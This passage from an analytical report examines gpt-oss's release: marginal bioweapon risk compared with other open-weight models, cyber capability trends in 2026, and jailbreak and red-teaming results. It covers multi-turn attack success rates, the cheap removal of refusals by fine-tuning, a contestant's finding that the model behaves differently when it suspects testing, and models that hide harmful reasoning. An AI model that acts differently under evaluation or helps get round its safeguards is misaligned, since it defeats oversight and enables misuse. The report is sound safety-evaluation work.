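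| SecureBio's four tests, on average | About 3 to 5 percentage points better than R1-0528 with a browser |

On three of OpenAI's four tests, at least one rival model came close to gpt-oss even after OpenAI had trained gpt-oss as an attacker might. Wallace and colleagues also compared the models as released, with no browser for gpt-oss, and again found that on most tests at least one other open-weight model scored at or near gpt-oss's level.

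General science scores are also consistent with little added capability, though they are only a rough check on a claim about biological weapons. OpenAI reported 80.1% for gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond without tools, and CAISI measured 81.3% for R1-0528 on its version of the same exam.

The exception, TroubleshootingBench, matters more than one test in four would suggest. Its questions cover physical details, such as how to break up a tissue sample, and are based on unpublished protocols that a model can't have memorized. With only 52 questions, a small lead would not have been statistically significant, so the gap was probably substantial. Both the original and the fine-tuned gpt-oss led, so the extra training can't fully explain the result. Every model still fell short of a strong human expert.

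SecureBio's result is weaker evidence against the claim. Its tests were so small that an average lead of 3 to 5 points could easily be chance. OpenAI also says that R1-0528's browsing software introduced some uncertainty, so R1-0528 might have done better with a different tool. But SecureBio finished before Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, and nobody ran them on its tests. OpenAI's statement that the two models had caught up rests on OpenAI's own tests.

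Readers have summarised these results differently. In his master's project at Tsinghua University, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) stresses that gpt-oss came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's closed model on tacit knowledge and that OpenAI itself said the release could add new capabilities. He also notes that R1-0528 and Kimi K2 performed comparably. The scores can therefore be read as a reason to worry about open-weight models in general, but also as reassurance about gpt-oss in particular.

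### Only gpt-oss got the extra training

Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the other open-weight models, but they tried to get past refusals on the Gryphon questions with jailbreaks and repeated attempts. Those models had no browser in OpenAI's own tests, but the team also tested Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial service apparently built on R1, to estimate how much browsing could add to an open model.

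Comparing a fine-tuned gpt-oss with rivals that were not fine-tuned can overstate what gpt-oss adds, which for OpenAI's purposes is the safer error. Suppose that gpt-oss scores 45 after fine-tuning and a rival scores 42 without it. If the same training would have lifted the rival to 48, gpt-oss adds nothing on that test, yet the published comparison shows it 3 points ahead. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they underestimate the rivals' worst-case capabilities, and say that a rival that outscores gpt-oss without fine-tuning is probably more capable.

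The argument has a limit, because OpenAI may not have got everything out of gpt-oss either:

true lead = measured lead + ability OpenAI missed in gpt-oss − ability it missed in the rival

The true lead here is the gap between the two models when an attacker has got the most out of each. The measured lead overstates it if OpenAI missed more of the rival's capability than of gpt-oss's. That is likely because much more work went into gpt-oss, but someone might later find a technique that works particularly well on gpt-oss.

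SecureBio's comparison was fairer than OpenAI's in one respect, because R1-0528 had a browser too. gpt-oss still scored higher, but only gpt-oss had been fine-tuned. If OpenAI had fine-tuned R1-0528 the same way, the lead of 3 to 5 points might well have disappeared.

Test scores also leave out things that matter to an attacker. Wallace and colleagues mention how easy a model is to run or fine-tune and how often it makes things up. Ease of running probably adds to the marginal risk of gpt-oss, which fits on one processor, while the full R1 is several times larger and needs several. A group that could not have run R1 might be able to run gpt-oss. Made-up answers may lower the marginal risk. Without a browser, gpt-oss got 78% of the answers wrong on a test of short factual questions, and a novice would struggle to spot the mistakes. OpenAI did not publish that figure for the rival open models,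 so it isn't clear whether gpt-oss was worse.

### Biology scores from another developer

The American company Reflection AI later tested 13 open-weight models, including gpt-oss-120b, on newer versions of SecureBio's tests. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) accompanied its own open-weight model, Beam, so Reflection AI is a competitor as well as an outside tester.

All 13 models scored between 48.3% and 61% on the human pathogen test, where SecureBio's reference score for human experts was 31%. On the molecular biology test, every model scored at least 43.2%, against a reference of 33%. The released gpt-oss therefore beat the expert reference on both tests without a browser or fine-tuning. The models' lead is more impressive because the experts had answered only questions matched to their specialities.

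These results agree with OpenAI's description of gpt-oss as very capable at answering written questions about biology. They can't confirm OpenAI's scores directly, because OpenAI used earlier versions of the tests and reported mainly on a fine-tuned model. They also don't test the claim about marginal risk, because Reflection AI compared gpt-oss with models from 2026 and did not include R1-0528, Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking.

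### How small steps add up

A developer who compares each release only with the last one can miss a large cumulative change. In this invented example, seven developers release open-weight models in turn. They all use the same test of hazardous skills, with a margin of error of 5 points, and agree that a model scoring 60 would be too dangerous to release.

| Release | Score | Lead over the best earlier model | Total rise |
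|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | – | – |
| Second | 44 | 4 | 4 |
| Third | 47 | 3 | 7 |
| Fourth | 51 | 4 | 11 |
| Fifth | 55 | 4 | 15 |
| Sixth | 59 | 4 | 19 |
| Seventh | 62 | 3 | 22 |

The ratchet objection to marginal risk is that each release becomes the baseline for the next, and the baseline can't come down because nobody can recall the weights. Every developer after the first can honestly report that its model is within the margin of error of one already available, including the seventh, whose model is over the threshold. Holding back the seventh model would achieve little, since attackers already have one that scores 59.

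Wallace and colleagues raise the objection themselves and answer that developers should also consider absolute risk. They believe gpt-oss passes on both counts. In the invented series, an absolute limit of 60 would stop the seventh release no matter how good the sixth was. OpenAI's other claim is that gpt-oss stayed below High capability, which is meant to serve as this kind of limit. OpenAI has published a definition of High and some expert scores that it uses as indicative thresholds, but it makes the final decision by weighing test results with other factors, so the limit is less sharp than the 60 in the example. Wallace and colleagues also expect that even small open-weight models may eventually reach High. They suggest that continued releases will need new methods, such as models that resist harmful training, and more investment in society's defences against biological threats.

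Other writers see the same weakness. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, says OpenAI's approach was based on "a moving target" and lacked external oversight. OpenAI did decide to release the model without such oversight, although it had outsiders review its method. The article adds that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable models without comparable evaluations. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) defends comparison with existing tools, because a model that only repeats what is cheap and accessible elsewhere adds little risk, but says most evaluations still don't make the comparison systematically. It also warns that a comparison on release day can't settle how much harm people will later do with the model.

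Reflection AI used the same reasoning when it released Beam. Beam scored 61% on the pathogen test, the highest of the 13 models and about twice the expert reference. But four other models scored 60% or more, and Reflection AI judged Beam's marginal contribution to biological weapons capability "immaterial relative to the open-weight baseline". Under its framework, a model gets the rating Beam received if it makes no material difference compared with similar open-weight models. OpenAI had justified gpt-oss by comparing it with three earlier models, and a year later Reflection AI included gpt-oss among the models it used to justify Beam.

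Reflection AI also ran a small trial with people that made the same kind of comparison. Twenty participants without a scientific education had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, half of them with Beam and half with the strongest version of Kimi K3, a newer model from Moonshot AI. The Beam group averaged 0.4 points and the Kimi group 6.6, but 17 of the 20 people scored zero, and one Kimi user scored 56, which was most of that group's total. No participants worked with the internet alone, so the trial could suggest that Beam gave no more help than Kimi K3, but it could not measure how much either model helped. The 17 zeros are mildly reassuring about novices, though the one high score is a reason not to rely on them too heavily.

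### Greenblatt's estimate of the harm

Ryan Greenblatt thought OpenAI's tests indicated fairly strongly that gpt-oss was not much better than other open-weight models at helping with biological weapons. But he considered the overall level of risk more relevant than the added risk for avoiding a race to the bottom between developers. He guessed there was a 25% chance that gpt-oss would turn out to meet OpenAI's High threshold.

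He also guessed that releasing gpt-oss would cause about 2,000 additional deaths from bioterrorism in expectation. This figure is an average of the possible death tolls, weighted by their probabilities, not a prediction that 2,000 people will die. A 1 in 10,000 chance of a pandemic that kills 20 million people would give the same figure, though by far the most likely outcome would be that nobody dies.

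Greenblatt explains his general reasoning in an earlier post, *When is it important that open weight models aren't released*. He estimates that openly releasing models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause around 100,000 expected deaths a year. He says COVID-19 killed about 30 million people, and supposes that such models would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". An increase of exactly 0.1% would give 30,000 expected deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 requires an increase more than three times as large, or pandemics worse than COVID-19. He calls the estimate quite uncertain, mainly because it depends on how many people with some competence would try.

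He didn't publish a calculation that gets from 100,000 to 2,000. The second figure is presumably lower because he thought gpt-oss was probably below that level of capability, and because other developers were releasing similar models anyway. He said the number would be higher if OpenAI were the only developer, or if the others were always at least as careful. His 2,000 is therefore already an estimate of marginal harm, and it shows that even a small marginal risk can mean large expected harm when the worst outcome is a pandemic.

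He still thought the release was net positive. His main worry is that much more powerful AI systems will escape human control, a risk he puts at roughly 30%. Open weights let researchers outside the large companies retrain models and study their internals, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. He thinks these benefits probably reduce the larger risk by enough to outweigh the deaths, but the deaths made him reluctant to endorse the release strongly.

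Someone who puts the risk of losing control at 1% could accept the rest of the argument and reach the opposite conclusion. Greenblatt himself says the trade would probably not be worth making if he expected governments and companies to handle future risks well. The size of the research benefit is also open to dispute. One commenter on the earlier post found little sign that safety researchers had used the full R1 and said they mostly worked with much smaller models, which are less useful to a terrorist.

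### The baseline in 2026

Open-weight models have improved a great deal since gpt-oss came out. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. It rated the model on par with GPT-5.2, a closed OpenAI model from December 2025, in overall ability, and with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in cyber ability.

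CAISI compared Z.ai's reported figures for GLM-5.2 with its own results. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with its rivals has never had this kind of check. CAISI reproduced Z.ai's scores on GPQA Diamond and a mathematics exam. But Z.ai had also placed the model's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On a private software test that CAISI built, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%, and CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than even the older Opus 4.6. A developer can therefore report accurate scores and still overstate how its model compares with others. Z.ai reported nothing on cyberattacks or safeguards, so CAISI had nothing to check on those subjects.

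In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimated how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cyberattacks. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, both of which FAR.AI had easily jailbroken. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months before it, and V4-Pro matched one from five months before. On a simulated attack against a company network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model nearly seven months older, while V4-Pro did worse. That gives a lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with the 6 to 10 months that UK AISI had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, when gpt-oss came out.

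Price has also changed. UK AISI reported that one long attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with either closed model used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Cheap attempts matter to an attacker who expects to fail many times. UK AISI may have slightly overstated the open models' lag because it made no special effort to draw out their abilities.

The baseline soon moved again. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) was first published on 23 July, days before Moonshot AI was due to release the model's weights. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the same simulated attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, on a network with no active defenders. A year earlier, neither gpt-oss nor o3 could finish any of OpenAI's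 simulated attacks without hints, although OpenAI used different networks.

None of this tests OpenAI's claim, which compared gpt-oss with what attackers could already download in August 2025. But the better models available in 2026 make the claim less relevant now, because an attacker has little reason to pick gpt-oss today, and whatever it added to the available tools has since shrunk. They also show that the ratchet is more than hypothetical, at least in cybersecurity.

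OpenAI's claim was also about biology, while UK AISI tested cyber abilities and warns that its results can't support inferences about other abilities. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive questions about biology but recorded only whether it answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were accurate. The best recent evidence on biology is Reflection AI's, and it suggests slower progress. The top score on the pathogen test was 61%, and gpt-oss got at least 48.3%, so the best open-weight model of 2026 led it by at most 13 points.

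To test the original claim, someone would have to give R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking the training that OpenAI gave gpt-oss and run all four on the same biology tests. The weights of all four are public. TroubleshootingBench would be the most useful test to start with, because gpt-oss had its clearest lead there.

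## gpt-oss: refusals, jailbreaks and removal of the safeguards

OpenAI removed gpt-oss's refusals before testing its capability, because an attacker could do the same. It also reported how well the released models' refusals work, mostly by comparing the models with o4-mini, a closed model of about the same general ability. OpenAI claims gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b perform about as well as o4-mini at declining forbidden requests and resisting known jailbreaks.

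### OpenAI's own scores

OpenAI had a language model judge whether each reply broke the relevant OpenAI policy. The score is the share of replies that did not. Refusals count as passes, and so do harmless or useless replies.

OpenAI graded three sets of prompts this way. On its standard set of forbidden requests, gpt-oss-120b passed at least 96.7% of the time in every category, but OpenAI says recent models do so well on this set that it no longer measures progress. A harder set, Production Benchmarks, consists mostly of long conversations that resemble real use. For the third set, a jailbreak test called StrongReject, OpenAI inserted known jailbreaks into requests from its refusal tests. The table restates some of the scores as failures.

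| Unsafe replies | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production Benchmarks, non-violent wrongdoing | 30.8% | 34.4% | 34.2% |
| Production Benchmarks, violent wrongdoing | 18.3% | 25.6% | 15.5% |
| Jailbreaks, non-violent crime | 2.1% | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| Jailbreaks, violence | 1.7% | 2.1% | 0.9% |

On Production Benchmarks, gpt-oss-120b beat o4-mini in nine of the 11 categories and tied in one. It did worse only on violent wrongdoing, which is probably the category closest to giving help with weapons. OpenAI mentions that gpt-oss-20b falls behind o4-mini there, but not that gpt-oss-120b does too. The gap between gpt-oss-120b and o4-mini is under three percentage points and could be due to chance, since OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts alongside the scores.

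gpt-oss-120b failed far more often in realistic conversations than under jailbreaks, probably because OpenAI deliberately made the conversations difficult, whereas the jailbreaks were already known and OpenAI had trained the models to resist jailbreaks. The low failure rates under jailbreaks are good evidence that gpt-oss resists familiar attacks, but much weaker evidence that it resists new ones.

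OpenAI trained gpt-oss to follow the system message, which the operator of a service writes, over anything a user types. It reports that in one test where users tried to override that message, gpt-oss-120b followed it 78.0% of the time and gpt-oss-20b 63.9%, compared with 91.7% for o4-mini. OpenAI concludes that developers may be less able to block jailbreaks of gpt-oss by adding instructions to the system message. This matters to businesses that run public chatbots but not to attackers who run a private copy, because they write the system message themselves.

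gpt-oss's reasoning is less restricted than its answers. OpenAI chose not to train the model to keep its reasoning harmless, because earlier research had found that models trained that way could learn to hide their thinking while still misbehaving. The reasoning can therefore include content that doesn't meet OpenAI's safety standards, and OpenAI advises developers not to show it to users unfiltered. Anyone who runs the model themselves can read all of it. DeepSeek's tests suggested that R1 often put harmful material in its reasoning and left it out of the answer, and gpt-oss may sometimes do the same.

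### What CAISI's average implies

CAISI also tested gpt-oss in its evaluation of DeepSeek, but NIST's announcement gives only the 8% jailbreak rate for US models as a group.

If the group figure of 8% is a simple average of all four US models tested, gpt-oss answered at most 32% of the malicious requests, and only if the other three answered none. The true figure is probably much lower. If Ticong's range of 5% to 12% for US models runs from the best model to the worst, gpt-oss answered at most 12%.

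gpt-oss could easily have been worse than the average, since hosted filters may have helped GPT-5 and Opus 4. But even 32% would be about a third of R1-0528's 94%, so gpt-oss, like GLM-5.2, was much harder to jailbreak than DeepSeek's models.

### Cisco's single-prompt and multi-turn tests

In 2026, Cisco tested both gpt-oss models and two related models, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. OpenAI built the safeguard models as classifiers, for example to filter a chatbot's inputs and outputs or label online content, and recommends the original gpt-oss models for chat. Cisco tested all four as chatbots, without filters or other protections, because anyone who downloads the weights can use them that way.

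| Attack success rate | Single prompt | Multi-turn conversation |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 7.24% | 61.22% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 12.33% | 78.57% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 14.17% | 79.59% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 17.55% | 91.84% |

Cisco's single-prompt success rate against gpt-oss-120b is several times the failure rates in OpenAI's jailbreak test. The two results don't contradict each other, because Cisco used a wide range of techniques and its own standard for success. The multi-turn rate is a more serious problem for OpenAI's claim that both models are "relatively robust to known jailbreaks". Attacks succeeded in six conversations out of ten, which is more than a reader would expect if they took that claim to describe the models' general resistance.

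Cisco doesn't say how many conversations it ran, but 98 per model is a plausible guess because all four multi-turn rates match whole numbers of successes out of 98 (60, 77, 78 and 90). If so, the rate for gpt-oss-120b has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Its lead over the other three models would probably be real, while the two middle models would differ by a single conversation.

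Each safeguard model did worse than the standard model of the same size in both of Cisco's tests, which is unsurprising because OpenAI didn't design the safeguard models for chat. Cisco describes them as giving "inconsistent security improvements", but that is more favorable than its overall figures support, and any improvements must have been limited to particular kinds of attack. Cisco didn't test how well the models work as filters, which would have meant giving them harmful and harmless text to label and counting the mistakes. A company that uses gpt-oss-safeguard to check another model's answers therefore can't tell from these results how many harmful answers will get past it.

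Cisco also concludes that model size matters more than safeguard training, but the two made a similar difference in the multi-turn test. The success rate was 13 to 18 points lower for the large model than for the small one, and 12 to 17 points lower for the standard version than for the safeguard version. Two sizes from one developer are also too few to support a general rule about larger models. As with its test of R1, Cisco had a commercial interest in an alarming result.

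### How the two kinds of test can disagree

The four models from Cisco's tests rank in the same order in the single-prompt and conversation tests. The order could have differed, because a model may be good at recognising a single harmful message but bad at noticing where a conversation is heading. In a conversation, the attacker can react to each refusal and can spread a harmful request over several messages that look harmless separately.

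Take two invented models, C and D. Model C gives in to 5% of opening messages, but if it refuses, each follow-up has a 20% chance of working. Model D gives in to 12% of opening messages and only 5% of follow-ups. The attacker's chance of success within five messages is:

1 − (1 − opening rate) × (1 − follow-up rate)^4

That comes to 61% for C and 28% for D. C would look safer in a single-prompt test, but D would look much safer in a five-message test.

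*Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Cisco's earlier study of eight open-weight models, including gpt-oss-20b, reported a similar pattern. It found that results in the two tests differed less for models whose developers had put more emphasis on safety than for models built mainly for capability.

gpt-oss-120b was the hardest of the four models to break in both tests. Cisco highlights that its attack success rate rose 8.5-fold from single prompts to conversations, the largest increase of the four, but this figure can mislead because it reflects a very low single-prompt rate. The rate for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b started at 17.55%, so it could not have risen more than 5.7-fold without passing 100%.

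For misuse of a downloaded model, where nobody can cut the attacker off, the multi-turn rate is the more relevant one.

### The $500,000 red-teaming challenge

On the day it released gpt-oss, OpenAI opened a public contest with a $500,000 prize fund to find flaws in gpt-oss-20b, Infosecurity Magazine reported. Contestants entered through Kaggle, a website for data science competitions. More than 5,900 people took part, according to *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025) from MCML, a German machine-learning research centre. They made over 600 submissions, and fifteen teams presented their work at a closing symposium, according to *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* by ndurner, a contestant.

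The contest can't provide a failure rate. Weedon (2025) notes in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'* that it rewarded "novel" vulnerabilities. Contestants therefore had no reason to count how often familiar attacks failed, and the judges could have found an attack that worked once in a thousand attempts as interesting as one that worked every time.

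Several contestants looked at how the model reasons about refusing. OpenAI had trained gpt-oss to think about whether a request is acceptable before answering, and the team from MCML studied weaknesses in this kind of safeguard. In ndurner's account, another team examined the model's internal activity to explain why its attack worked, which requires access to the weights. The attack also worked on o4-mini, a closed model. That result fits OpenAI's claim that the models are about equally robust, although here both were vulnerable. It also means that people can use an open model to develop attacks on a closed one.

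*Mind the Gap* (2025) tested gpt-oss-20b on 50 requests drawn at random from HarmBench, with no jailbreak. The model refused 38 and did not refuse the other 12 (24%). With so few requests, the true non-refusal rate could be anywhere from about 14% to 37%. Some of the 12 may not have been dangerous, because HarmBench includes copyright requests. The test used the lowest reasoning setting, partly because other research had found that less reasoning can weaken a model's defences. The non-refusal rate might be lower at other settings, but anyone running the weights can choose the lowest one.

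In *Kaggle OpenAI Red-Teaming Challenge*, ndurner reports "evaluation-aware" inconsistency, where the model behaved differently when a prompt suggested that someone was testing it. If this is common, refusal rates from obvious tests may not match those in ordinary use. This is one contestant's result, and he announced it before finishing the full technical report. He also found that gpt-oss-20b did not reliably put the operator's instructions first, which agrees with OpenAI's own scores.

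OpenAI can use the submissions for later models and for advice to developers, but it cannot use them to repair copies of gpt-oss that people have already downloaded.

### Removing the refusals

Before the release, Wallace and colleagues showed that retraining could bring gpt-oss's refusals close to 0% while preserving its scores on general benchmarks. In the model card, OpenAI calls the approach potentially "highly effective" and says it had made versions of other recent models, including ChatGPT Agent, in the same way.

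OpenAI used its own training system, so its experiment doesn't show what removal would cost an outsider. Volkov removed the refusals from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for less than $2.50 in computing, which suggests that it would be cheap. gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion parameters and a different internal design, so the cost won't be exactly the same, but it would have to be hundreds of times higher to deter anyone with a serious plan.

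OpenAI conceded that attackers could remove gpt-oss's refusals, and it based its assurance about severe harm on what the model could do without them. Showing that the refusals can be removed easily therefore wouldn't refute that assurance. Critics would have to show that the altered model is better at biology or hacking than OpenAI found. Cisco's 61% attack success rate doesn't refute the assurance either, because an attacker who gets past the refusals by conversation reaches at most the abilities that OpenAI tried to measure directly.

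The argument has a drawback for OpenAI, because the assurance then depends entirely on the capability tests. If OpenAI underestimated what gpt-oss can do, the refusals will stop only people who can't or won't get round them.

The argument also covers only the severe harms that OpenAI tested for. Production Benchmarks includes harassment, hate, self-harm and sexual content involving minors, and a model doesn't need High capability to write a threatening message. OpenAI has no equivalent finding that the model is too weak to add much risk of these harms, so removing the refusals takes away a protection against them.

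### What refusals are still good for

Refusals mostly help people who aren't trying to defeat them. Someone in distress who asks a chatbot about self-harm is unlikely to try to retrain it to remove its refusals, and gpt-oss-120b gave an unsafe reply in only 5.0% of the difficult conversations about self-harm intent, compared with 13.8% for o4-mini. A school or small business that installs the model gets reasonable behaviour without having to train it. These benefits are worthwhile, and they reach far more people than would want help with a weapon.

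Refusals may also discourage casual misuse, since some people will give up when the model refuses. This effect weakens once someone publishes an altered copy, as happened with Llama 3 70B within three weeks of its release.

gpt-oss-20b is easier to run than gpt-oss-120b but less well protected. It works on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have, and it did worse than the larger model in both of Cisco's tests and in every category of OpenAI's jailbreak test. It is also less capable, which limits the harm somewhat. It scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, against 80.1% for gpt-oss-120b. Developers who offer either model to the public can add filters and train it further to resist the jailbreaks they encounter. OpenAI says some developers will need extra safeguards to match the protection built into its own hosted products.
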